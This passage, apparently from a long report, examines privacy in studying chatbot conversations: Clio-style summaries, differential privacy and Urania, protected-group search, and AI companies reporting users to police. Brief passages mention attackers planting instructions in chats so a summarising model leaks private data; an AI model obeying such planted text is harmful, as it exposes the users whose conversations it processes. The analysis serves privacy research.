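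The two versions of Clio are also not fully separate. When a research study finds a group of people breaking the rules, Anthropic routinely passes the aggregated result to its safety staff. The result doesn't identify those people, but staff could presumably look for the same behaviour with the version that links results to accounts. This may be the most useful thing the research version does for safety, since it can show staff where to look before they examine anyone's account. It also makes the privacy of the people studied depend partly on what the research finds.

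### Quoting users or sorting them

How much a system like Clio leaks depends heavily on how it writes its descriptions. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted identifying details, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. Mehta then grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups that contained planted details, 50 had descriptions that repeated at least one of them.

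Mehta's defence was to publish only groups of at least 25 conversations and to delete anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or another planted detail. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The deletion was probably the main reason the leaks stopped, because all 32 remaining groups still contained planted details, and a large group can leak as easily as a small one if its description quotes somebody. The test was also easy, since Mehta had written the deletion rules to recognise the planted patterns. The rules wouldn't have caught the combination of age, gender and illness that gave away the patients in Annamalai and colleagues' study.

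*CanaryBench* shows that a minimum group size offers little protection by itself, because requiring a description to cover many people doesn't limit how much it reveals about any one of them. The paper didn't test Clio, which paraphrases conversations and is instructed to omit identifying details.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, avoids much of this risk by not publishing free-form descriptions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used models to sort conversations into preset categories, and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all use. According to Harvard, software first removed identifying details from the study's roughly 1.1 million conversations, and no researcher saw what any user had written. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* adds that the researchers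 worked in a secure system that ran only approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

A fixed category such as "health advice" can't include the name of a patient's disease, however somebody tampers with the data. Annamalai and colleagues accept that fixed categories make open-ended leaks unlikely, but they think an attacker could still learn something from rare combinations of labels, and could plant conversations to push a small group over the minimum of 100. They haven't tested this on OpenAI's system. Fixed categories also miss any kind of use that nobody has thought of in advance. A system that relied on them would have recorded the spam network's requests as ordinary writing or marketing, and nobody would have noticed that hundreds of accounts were asking for the same thing.

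## Differential privacy and its limit on finding one person in danger

Clio depends on a model's judgement that a description identifies nobody, and the attack on a copy of Clio showed how that judgement can fail. Differential privacy instead offers a mathematical guarantee. A system adds random noise to what it publishes, so that the results would be almost as likely if any one person's data were different. This works very well for measuring how common a problem is. But the noise makes it as hard for a rescuer as for a snoop to find Nadia, the nurse whose husband has threatened to kill her.

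### What the guarantee means

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one person's data, and a program $M$ that computes a result from a dataset partly at random. $M$ is differentially private if the following holds for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Changing one person's data can raise the probability of any result to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, a result can become about 11% more likely, with ε = 1 about 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 10 about 22,000 times as likely.

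The limit also applies to whatever people do with the result afterwards. Suppose Nadia's husband reads a report published with ε = 1 and δ = 0. The chance that it makes him suspect she is leaving is at most about 2.7 times what it would have been if she had asked Claude for a recipe instead.

The allowance δ matters when a result would be impossible without one person's data. Suppose a system publishes words from users' chats, and only Nadia has mentioned a certain women's refuge. Without her data, the chance of publishing the refuge's name is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. With δ set at one in a million, the system may publish a word that many people use, but the chance that it publishes the refuge's name is at most one in a million.

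The simplest use of differential privacy is to add noise to a count. One common method adds a random whole number $k$ with probability

$$\Pr[k] = \frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\; e^{-\varepsilon |k|}$$

Suppose 400 people other than Nadia asked for help leaving a violent partner, and ε = 1.

| Published figure | Probability without Nadia (true count 400) | Probability with Nadia (true count 401) |
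|---|---|---|
| 399 | 17% | 6% |
| 400 | 46% | 17% |
| 401 | 17% | 46% |
| 402 | 6% | 17% |

In every row, one probability is 2.7 times the other, as the definition allows. A reader who sees 401 has slightly more reason to think Nadia is included, but can't be confident. The published figure is within three of the true count 97% of the time, so an analyst loses almost no accuracy.

Each answer weakens the protection. Somebody who asked the same question a hundred times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and recover the true count. The ε values of separate answers add up, so an organisation has to set a limit on their total and stop answering once it reaches that limit.

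### Urania

Text is harder to protect than a count, because a description can reveal a person in so many ways. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a system built at Google that summarises chatbot conversations with a differential privacy guarantee. It works in four steps:

1. **Grouping.** Urania summarises and groups conversations much as Clio does, but it adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups, so that no single conversation has much influence on them.
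2. **Dropping small groups.** Urania adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that fall below a minimum.
3. **Choosing keywords.** For each conversation in a sample from the group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
4. **Writing.** A model writes a title and description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

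For Nadia's conversation, the model might pick "relationships", "safety" and "advice". Her husband's name and her city wouldn't be on the list, so they couldn't reach the model that writes the description. The limit of five keywords reduces the noise needed, because the noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one conversation could change. The list itself could reveal private information, so one version of Urania takes it from public chats. Others add a word only if its count in the private chats is high enough after the system adds noise to it.

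Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, say the guarantee makes it impossible for the final model to reveal sensitive data, even if an attacker plants instructions in a chat. That is nearly right when the keywords come from a public list, but the guarantee only limits probabilities, and Urania's limits are loose. The ε values of its parts add up to 5 at the strictest setting tested and 17 at the loosest, where including one conversation can make a result up to 24 million times as likely. The guarantee also covers one conversation, not one user, so the total ε for someone with ten conversations could be ten times as high.

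Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version of it to compare with Urania. They ran both on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the simplified version's topics Urania also found. They then used a language model to judge which system's summaries were better.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Clio-like topics that Urania found | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
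| No noise | no limit | 91% | not tested |
| Very low | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High | 5 | 8% | 64% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest, so much of the detail was lost. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping consistently leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

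The judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence of quality. When a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged less than 1.4. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio-like system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people might notice the loss of detail more than the judge did.

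The Urania paper tested privacy with 100 invented conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical matter, by running each system with and without that conversation. An attacker then tried to tell from the summaries whether it had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio-like system. With only 200 runs, a difference that small could be due to chance. The attack was also much weaker than the one on the copy of Clio. Urania ran with ε = 21 in this test, which guarantees almost no privacy, so the low score is better evidence of a weak attack than of a strong guarantee.

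Much stricter settings are practical when the questions are simpler. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that studies how people use the Recorder app on Pixel phones. A model labels each use inside a sealed part of a server's processor, and only totals come out. According to slides from a 2026 talk published by the computing association USENIX, the step that finds which labels occur has an ε of 1 for each user.

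### Why a private alarm misses almost everyone

Now suppose a company wants to raise an alarm about Nadia herself and promises her differential privacy against whoever receives it. Let $D'$ be the dataset in which her messages are harmless, and $D$ the same dataset except that her messages show she is in danger. Let $S$ be every result that includes an alarm about her, and α the probability of such an alarm when her messages are harmless. The definition then gives

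$$\Pr[\text{alarm when she is in danger}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$$

A company with many millions of users needs a tiny α, or it will get more false alarms than it can handle. The table shows the best possible detection rate when α is one in a million and δ is zero.

| ε | Highest possible chance of detecting the danger |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 148 in a million |
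| 10 | 2.2% |
| 13.71 | 90% |

If 100 users were in danger and ε were 1, the company's chance of finding even one of them would be at most about 1 in 3,700. To find 90% of them, the company would need an ε of at least ln(900,000), or about 13.7. An alarm could then be 900,000 times as likely when Nadia was in danger as when she wasn't, so anyone who saw it would learn about her danger, which the guarantee was supposed to hide.

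Some versions of the definition, including Urania's, compare a dataset with and without one record. Replacing a harmless record with an alarming one then takes two steps, a removal and an addition, which doubles the exponent. With ε = 1, the best detection rate rises to 7.4 in a million, still too low to be useful.

Raising δ doesn't help either. Catching 90% of dangers that way would require a δ of about 0.9, which would also permit a program that published each user's entire chat history with 90% probability.

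*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) shows that, for any two neighbouring datasets with different correct answers, a differentially private yes-or-no answer must be wrong on at least one of them with probability at least $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. With ε = 1, this minimum is about 27%. If the company accepted an alarm with that error rate in both directions, and 100 of its 100 million users were in danger, the alarm would find about 73 of them and falsely report about 27 million other people.

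Differential privacy, by definition, limits how reliably any detector that satisfies it can tell whether one person is in danger. Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved the δ = 0 version of this limit as a reassurance about snoops. They showed that when ε is small, someone trying to work out one person's data from the published results does hardly better than chance. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) describes the guarantee as equivalent to a set of limits on false alarms and missed detections. The same limits apply to a rescuer, who is also trying to learn about one person from the results.

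### What the limit doesn't rule out

Differential privacy is a much more demanding standard than narrowness. If a drug dog alerts to 90% of suitcases with drugs and 10% of those without, its alerts satisfy differential privacy with ε = 2.2, and a more accurate dog would need a higher ε. The dog reveals nothing about the owner's clothes, but that doesn't lower its ε, because the definition protects every fact about the suitcase equally, including the drugs. A good narrow detector reveals one fact about a person almost completely, whereas a system with a small ε reveals hardly anything about anyone, so the two can't be combined for the same person and the same recipient. This limit doesn't mean that narrow detectors are useless or that they expose harmless people, who would still face only a one-in-a-million chance of an alarm in the example with ε = 13.7.

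Differential privacy can still reveal a danger that affects many people. Suppose a noisy counter with ε = 1 tracks messages about poisoning from a particular batch of drugs, with at most one message per person, and raises an alarm when the published figure reaches 14. The probability of an alarm is about 0.6 in a million if nobody has been poisoned, 1.7 in a million if one person has, and 99.9% if 20 people have. A health department could warn the whole city without learning who any of the 20 were. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* takes the same approach to unusual records in general. It calls detecting outliers and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and offers ways to count outliers instead of reporting them.

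Differential privacy also allows a person's own device to warn her, because it limits what other people can learn from a result. They learn nothing from a warning that appears only on Nadia's phone unless they see the screen. Apple's nudity warnings avoid the problem this way. But Nadia already knows she is in danger, and her husband reads her phone.

### Protecting everyone except the people being sought

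The main way to get around the limit is to withdraw the guarantee from some people, an approach Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*. They divide a population into a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with a dangerous infection, and a protected group of everyone else. The data are a network of contacts, such as a record of who phones whom, and each person's contacts are private. Investigators can see the whole network but don't know who belongs to the targeted group. They can find out for certain whether someone does by investigating that person, perhaps through surveillance or a medical test, but they don't have the resources to investigate everybody.

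The new definition, protected differential privacy, keeps the old inequality with δ = 0 but applies it only to pairs of networks that have the same targeted people and differ in the contacts of one protected person. It gives no guarantee about links between targeted people or about who is targeted.

Even a list containing only guilty people can expose someone innocent. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* describes a hypothetical patient with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to an uncle who specialises in the disease and to a small-town doctor. If the police arrest both men for fraud connected with the disease, neighbours may wonder how investigators got from one to the other and guess that the patient was the link.

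The search algorithm prevents this by adding noise only where a protected person might be such a link:

1. Starting from a known target, investigators check all of that person's contacts. They do the same for every new target they find, until they have found the whole cluster.
2. The algorithm gives everyone they haven't yet checked a score, such as the number of contacts that person shares with the known targets.
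3. It adds random noise to each score, and investigators check people in order of the noisy scores until they find another target.
4. They return to the first step with the new target.

The first step needs no noise because the algorithm reports only confirmed targets, and which of them it reaches within a cluster depends only on links between targets. In the third step, the patient's contacts could determine which target investigators find next. But changing one protected person's contacts can change a target's score by at most one, so moderate noise is enough to hide those contacts. If each search for a new cluster adds ε to the privacy loss, the total for finding $k$ clusters is $(k-1)\varepsilon$, however many people the investigators check.

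Kearns and colleagues tried this on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared in a film together, and another of 956,043 scientists, linked if they had written a paper together. Neither network contained real targets, so the researchers created some by simulating an infection that spread from person to person and then making some of the infected people immune, which broke the targets into clusters. Each search for a new cluster used an ε of 0.05, so finding 14 clusters would give a total ε of 0.65 and multiply any risk to a protected person by at most 1.9.

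The results on the actors' network depended on how the targets were grouped:

- **One dominant cluster.** The private search found nearly as many targets as a search without noise, and the risk multiplier levelled off at about 1.17.
- **Several large clusters.** The private search lagged further behind, because it spent more time looking for new clusters.
- **Many small clusters.** Both searches found only a few targets, and the private one found slightly fewer.

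The multiplier stayed below 2 throughout, and results on the scientists' network were similar. This is good evidence that the noise does little harm to the search when targets know one another, as members of a terrorist cell do. Its relevance to other dangers is doubtful, because the simulation placed the targets close together. Women with violent partners mostly don't know each other, so they would probably resemble the scattered targets that neither search found. A search through contacts would do little for Nadia, even without privacy protection.

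### Who loses protection

The theorem holds for any division of the population, even if a government puts journalists' sources in the targeted group, so someone has to decide who belongs there before applying it. Kearns and colleagues fairly observe that few would argue for giving actual terrorists privacy rights. But their other example is people with an infection, who have done nothing wrong and may want privacy as much as anyone. If the targets were people in danger, such as victims of domestic violence, they would lose the privacy guarantee.

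Protected people also lose more privacy than the risk multiplier suggests. The guarantee limits only what outsiders can work out from the final list. Investigators have the entire network from the start, and they investigate many innocent people on the way to each target. Kearns and colleagues call this separate loss of privacy "intrusion" and say that their method trades one kind of loss for the other. More noise hides people's contacts better but usually sends investigators to more of the wrong people. Roth told the Association of American Universities that the question was how to intrude as little as possible while still catching terrorists, but the guarantee doesn't limit intrusion. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, points out that investigating everyone would satisfy the definition perfectly, with ε = 0, because the investigators would never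 need to use the network.

The guarantee also requires the investigations to be secret. If officers interview someone's friends, the friends learn that the search led to that person, which may reveal whom the person knows. Secretly intercepting emails avoids this problem. Preferring secret methods makes sense on an access account of privacy if only access by outsiders counts, but on a republican view, surveillance that its subjects can't discover or challenge is the worst kind.

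In this model, an investigation always gives the right answer, and a person's status is a fixed fact, separate from the private data. Neither condition would hold for a messaging company looking for danger in messages, because its classifier makes mistakes and the messages are themselves the private data. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether a rigorous guarantee is possible when the private data determine who is targeted.

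Asif and colleagues offer a partial answer for one type of target, a record that differs from nearly all others. They argue that fixing the protected group in advance doesn't work here, because whether a record is unusual depends on the other records, so even a list of the protected records can leak information. Their alternative, "sensitive privacy", fully protects every record that is normal or would become normal if a few other records were added or removed. The more unusual a record is beyond that, the less privacy it has and the more accurately the system can identify it.

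The method Asif and colleagues propose can be much more accurate than any differentially private one. Suppose a record counts as unusual if at most 100 records resemble it, the system allows for changes of up to 10 records, and ε = 0.25. For a record with no more than 50 others like it, the best differentially private method gives the wrong answer 44% of the time, while theirs is wrong less than once in 20,000 times.

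Sensitive privacy works much better for detecting bank fraud, where a strange transaction is often a suspicious one, than for finding people in danger. Nadia's request for advice about leaving her husband may look like thousands of others, in which case sensitive privacy would hide her just as well as ordinary differential privacy does. Someone with a rare illness or an unfamiliar religion might stand out and lose protection without being in danger.

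## When chatbot companies report users to the police

Helping a particular person requires knowing who they are, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. Many organisations compromise by keeping information closed except in an emergency, when certain staff can open it. Engineers call this break-glass escalation, after fire alarms that are set off by breaking a pane of glass. Chatbot companies use a version of it when they read a flagged conversation and give the user's details to the police.

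### Breaking the glass in a hospital

A hospital's computer system might normally let a nurse open only the records of patients on her own ward. That rule could kill somebody who arrives unconscious in another department, so hospitals let staff override it. A typical override works like this:

1. The nurse asks for a record that her role doesn't cover.
2. The system warns her that she is going outside her normal access and asks for a reason.
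3. She enters one, and the record opens without anyone else's permission.
4. The system logs who opened the record, when and why.
5. Managers can check the log later and discipline anybody who was only curious.

The check comes afterwards because asking for permission first could take too long. The check protects patients only if overrides are rare enough for someone to review them.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records, which were kept in a Siemens system called DocuLive, according to a conference review published by IEEE. It found that staff used the access override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Nobody could realistically search the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons in it were stock phrases or gave little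 information.

Most of those staff were probably doing their jobs. Hospital care is unpredictable, and patients move between departments faster than an administrator can update everyone's access. But when staff override access limits thousands of times for legitimate reasons, misuse is very hard to spot.

A chatbot company that reports a user to the police overrides the user's privacy twice, first when an employee reads a private conversation and again when the company shares it with the police. A hospital's emergency "break-the-glass" override is meant to benefit the patient whose record is opened, whereas a police report usually treats the user as the danger. The user may learn about the report only when officers arrive.

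### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an attacker carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier but had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described this in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence.

In June 2025, an automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

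O'Leary didn't describe what the user had written, so outsiders can't tell from her letter whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting and accuses OpenAI's executives of trying to hide and then downplay its role, but O'Leary confirmed neither claim.

The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back missed a second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI then gave that account to the police. A ban may stop a chatbot from helping with an attack, but it doesn't protect the people in danger, and it can leave the company unable to monitor someone it has just judged worrying.

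OpenAI described its reporting rule publicly in August 2025, two months after the ban. Futurism quotes the rule as allowing a small team of reviewers to refer cases that involve "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Requiring imminence keeps the police away from people with vague, angry thoughts. But the requirement suits sudden violence, such as a bar fight, better than a planned attack, such as a school shooting, because an attacker may plan for months and has no reason to tell a chatbot the date.

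### What OpenAI changed

Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary listed what the company had changed and what it would do next:

- **Reporting criteria.** OpenAI had made them more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases.
- **Police contacts.** At the ministers' request, OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with the Canadian police.
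- **Banned users.** It would get better at recognising people who open new accounts, starting with the most dangerous.
- **Automated flags.** It would periodically review the cut-offs at which its software flags possible violence.
- **Support.** ChatGPT would try harder to calm users down and direct them to helplines in their own area.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. But she wrote that the company had begun refining those criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least part of the change came before the attack. The account had already been closed by then, and apparently nobody looked at it again. Checking recent bans against the new criteria might have identified it in time. O'Leary's commitments don't include such a check, though it would require OpenAI to keep old conversations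 for longer and have staff reread many of them.

It is easy to write criteria that catch a known attacker, so judging them requires knowing how many other accounts looked like this one in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anybody. O'Leary gave no figure, although she promised to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

No one can know what a report would have achieved. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have visited once, found nothing they could charge, and left. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief executive apologised to the town in April. By October, Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) was describing mounting legal battles over whether AI companies do too much or too little to prevent violence.

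### Three reports from Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known reports concern users in San Francisco, Florida and South Korea. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the San Francisco police report, which The San Francisco Standard had obtained. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned the account and called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, telling them that the man intended to kill its employees. A spokesperson confirmed the company's role and called it "our safeguards process working as intended". The man told the Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

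In Florida, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home and that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September. The arrest and charge are well established, but the quoted words and the account of how Anthropic found them come from the arrest report. According to that report, software flagged the messages and a human review team read them before the company contacted the police. As of early October, Anthropic had not commented publicly. The sheriff says the woman later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

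The South Korean case began on 24 November, when a man in his forties lost his temper with Claude and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help, and that the police traced the man through his IP address. Officers went to his flat on 2 December to look for explosives, with a tactical unit on standby, and found none. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. According to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), the police confirmed the visit and its result to AFP, but the account of Anthropic's report to the FBI comes from local media.

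The table compares the three threats with the details that O'Leary said a dangerous user might leave out.

| Place | Target | Means | Timing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Amodei and Anthropic's staff | A rifle he said he had bought | None reported | Nearly four days until Anthropic called the police |
| Florida | A sheriff's office | A gun she said she had just got | None reported | At most four days until the arrest was reported |
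| South Korea | Anthropic's headquarters | A bomb, with no sign that he had one | None reported | Eight days until the visit |

A rule requiring all three details would probably have excluded all of these users. In South Korea, that would have spared a harmless man a search of his home. Excluding the Florida user is much harder to justify, because someone who threatens a particular building and then mentions a new gun is worth checking on, even if she turns out to have been writing a diary.

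The delays are odd for supposedly urgent threats. An iPhone calls an ambulance 20 seconds after an apparent crash. If Anthropic's reviewers believed that a man with a rifle was about to kill their colleagues, they should have called the police on the Friday. They may have seen the message late, or spent the weekend deciding whether he was serious. A slow, careful decision is defensible, but it means the company reports people it finds worrying, not only those it thinks are about to attack.

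Anthropic's published policies allow it to report users to the police in some cases. Constantin quotes its privacy policy as allowing disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Moon describes a narrower rule, limited to emergencies with a risk of death or serious injury. Both describe what Anthropic is allowed to do. Brinsa complains that nothing public explains who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that staff read and decide not to report.

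Outsiders have had to count these reports from news coverage. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article whose headline describes the Florida case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. The South Korean case would bring the total to at least four. This count omits any report that never made the news, and quiet visits to harmless people are the least likely to be covered. European companies that scan for child abuse images have to publish error rates, although the figures are patchy. A similar table for threats, showing how many conversations were flagged, read and reported and what the police found, would answer most of Brinsa's questions without identifying anyone.

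### What the police get to see

In San Francisco, Anthropic refused to show the police the man's messages, citing an internal policy. In The American Prospect, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw objects that the company reported him for what he typed and then withheld the evidence.

By the usual standard for a narrow detector, Anthropic did well because it disclosed a danger and kept the conversation private. An alarm alone is enough when the recipient can check it independently, as an ambulance crew can when it reaches a wrecked car. Officers who are told only that a man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" can't check the threat that way, because the best evidence of whether he meant it is the exact wording and what came before it. They have to rely on the company's judgement or question him. For this kind of danger, showing the police the threatening messages and a few surrounding ones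 would probably be fairer to the user than showing them nothing.

This matters more because Anthropic was itself the target in San Francisco and South Korea, not a neutral observer. Its staff had good reason to be afraid. Brinsa notes that a few days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But frightened people aren't the best judges of whether a threat against them is a joke, and a company may react faster to a threat against its own chief executive than to one against a stranger's wife.

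Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expresses some sympathy for Anthropic in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, because a company that stays silent faces "significant liability" if a crime follows. He expects AI companies to report more people as public hatred of the companies grows, even though they will know that some of those people shouldn't be targets. The incentives favor reporting, since a missed attack can bring a company lawsuits and a summons from four ministers, while a mistaken report mostly burdens the user and the police.

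Boguslaw makes the much broader accusation that Anthropic is building a system to monitor activists. His evidence includes a job advertisement that lists "activism" beside terrorism and crime among the threats to investigate, and an interview in which security staff describe steering an executive away from a protest. Anthropic has also said that it tracks people of interest over time. Large companies commonly do such things, and Boguslaw's article does not show that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists. It is better evidence of how easily the trigger could widen, since the company's own employees decide what counts as a threat to it and users cannot see the definition.

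The reviewers may also help to create the offence. Prosecutors charged the woman under a Florida law that covers threats sent in a way that another person may view. She was typing to a chatbot, and if the arrest report is accurate, only Anthropic's reviewers read her words before the police did. Moon reports that the Korean police were considering a similar question, whether a man can be charged for a threat he made to a chatbot and never posted publicly.

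### Where to put the threshold

The case for a low threshold is simple. A mistaken visit is unpleasant, but a massacre is far worse, so the police should check even unlikely threats. Suppose *p* is the probability that a flagged user is really going to attack, *v* the value of preventing the attack, and *q* the chance that a police visit prevents it. Let *c* be the harm that a visit does to a harmless person, and *d* the harm that each report does by making other people afraid to confide. A report then does more good than harm if

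$$p > \frac{c + d}{qv + c}$$

This example uses the harm of one mistaken visit as its unit, so *c* = 1, and assumes that preventing an attack does as much good as 1,000 mistaken visits do harm. These figures are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

| Assumptions | Lowest probability worth reporting | Harmless people visited for each attacker, at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A visit always works and reports don't affect trust (*q* = 1, *d* = 0) | 0.1% | 1,000 |
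| A visit always works, but each report damages trust (*q* = 1, *d* = 20) | 2.1% | 47 |
| A visit works one time in ten, with the same damage to trust (*q* = 0.1, *d* = 20) | 21% | 4 |

If the only harm a report does is to cause an awkward conversation on the doorstep, the police should visit almost anybody who mentions a gun. Because real attacks are rare, they would then make an enormous number of visits for very few attacks. The case for a higher threshold depends on whether visits work and whether reports frighten other people into silence. Companies know very little about either.

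A police visit may also be dangerous. Officers who expect a man with a rifle arrive armed, and the person who opens the door may be drunk, terrified or having a breakdown. False alarms can arise because novelists, players of violent role-playing games and people furious with a sheriff all write sentences that look like threats. Some false alarms could be deliberate. Futurism raises the possibility of "swatting", in which someone impersonates an enemy and types threats so that armed police will raid the enemy's home. Misusing a chatbot's reporting system this way would require only an account that appeared to belong to somebody else, whereas making trouble for Apple would have required constructing images with matching hashes.

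### The duty to protect in Tarasoff

Psychotherapists have faced the same decision for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, and they held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

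Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the state's supreme court ruled that confidentiality has a limit. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

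Justice Clark, in dissent, thought the ruling would cause more violence than it prevented. Dangerous people would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts from therapists, and therapists who feared lawsuits would lock up harmless patients. The majority accepted that therapists often can't predict violence reliably, but answered that saving a life justified the risk of an unnecessary warning.

*Tarasoff*, which people often cite in favour of reporting, is a poor argument for telling only the police. The psychologist did tell them, and it didn't help. Tarasoff herself could have made the best use of the information. OpenAI's new procedure concentrates on getting information to officers quickly, and O'Leary's list of commitments doesn't include warning a likely victim, although the police might pass on a warning in some cases.

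A chatbot company also knows less than a therapist does. Poddar's psychologist had talked to him over several sessions and could have asked him what he meant. A reviewer has a transcript and a few minutes, and may not know whether the user is 15 or 50, which is a good reason not to blame a reviewer for every missed attack. The company's one advantage is that it can examine everybody's conversations. But *Tarasoff* only created a duty to act on a danger the therapist had already heard about, much like Singer's duty to save a child he sees drowning in a pond, and did not require therapists to search for dangers.

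The best-known attempt to measure the effects of such duties supports Justice Clark. American states adopted different rules at different times, some requiring therapists to give warnings and others only allowing it. The economist Griffin Edwards used these differences in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) to estimate that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients and awkward questions.

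The full 5% increase in homicides is hard to believe. Most killers aren't in therapy, so a rule about therapists could raise all homicides by that much only if treatment prevented a remarkable number of killings. Homicide rates in the states also changed for many other reasons in those years, and a comparison like this can't account for all of them. Edwards's result is still a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives on balance, and a reason to prefer rules that permit reports over rules that require them.

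### Will people stop confiding?

Some people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and the Florida woman apparently thought she was doing that. Her sheriff said users "need to understand that you are never truly anonymous". If users believe him, some will stop confiding in chatbots.

There is good evidence that people change their behaviour when they learn that somebody may be watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism, which were legal to read, fell suddenly after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much the American government was monitoring online. Chatbot users might react less strongly because they get more from a conversation than from an encyclopedia, or more strongly because they reveal more about themselves.

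Who stops matters a great deal, because a man who is seriously planning an attack has the strongest reason to keep quiet or switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where no company can flag anything. People who are only venting have less reason to consider either. If the planners leave and the others stay, a larger share of the remaining alarms will be false. But many offenders are careless, like those Facebook's scanning caught, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker apparently went back to ChatGPT after being caught once.

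Silence can also harm people who are no danger to others. Somebody who is frightened by his own violent thoughts may be better off discussing them with a chatbot that tries to calm him than with nobody. The same is true of a depressed teenager who wrongly assumes that any mention of death will bring the police. Companies could reduce this harm by explaining in the chat what they report and what they don't. Vague rules frighten people whom the company would never report, which makes secrecy about the reporting threshold hard to defend. Publishing the threshold would teach a few attackers what to avoid, but they can already guess that announcing a shooting would get them reported.

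### Help that doesn't involve the police

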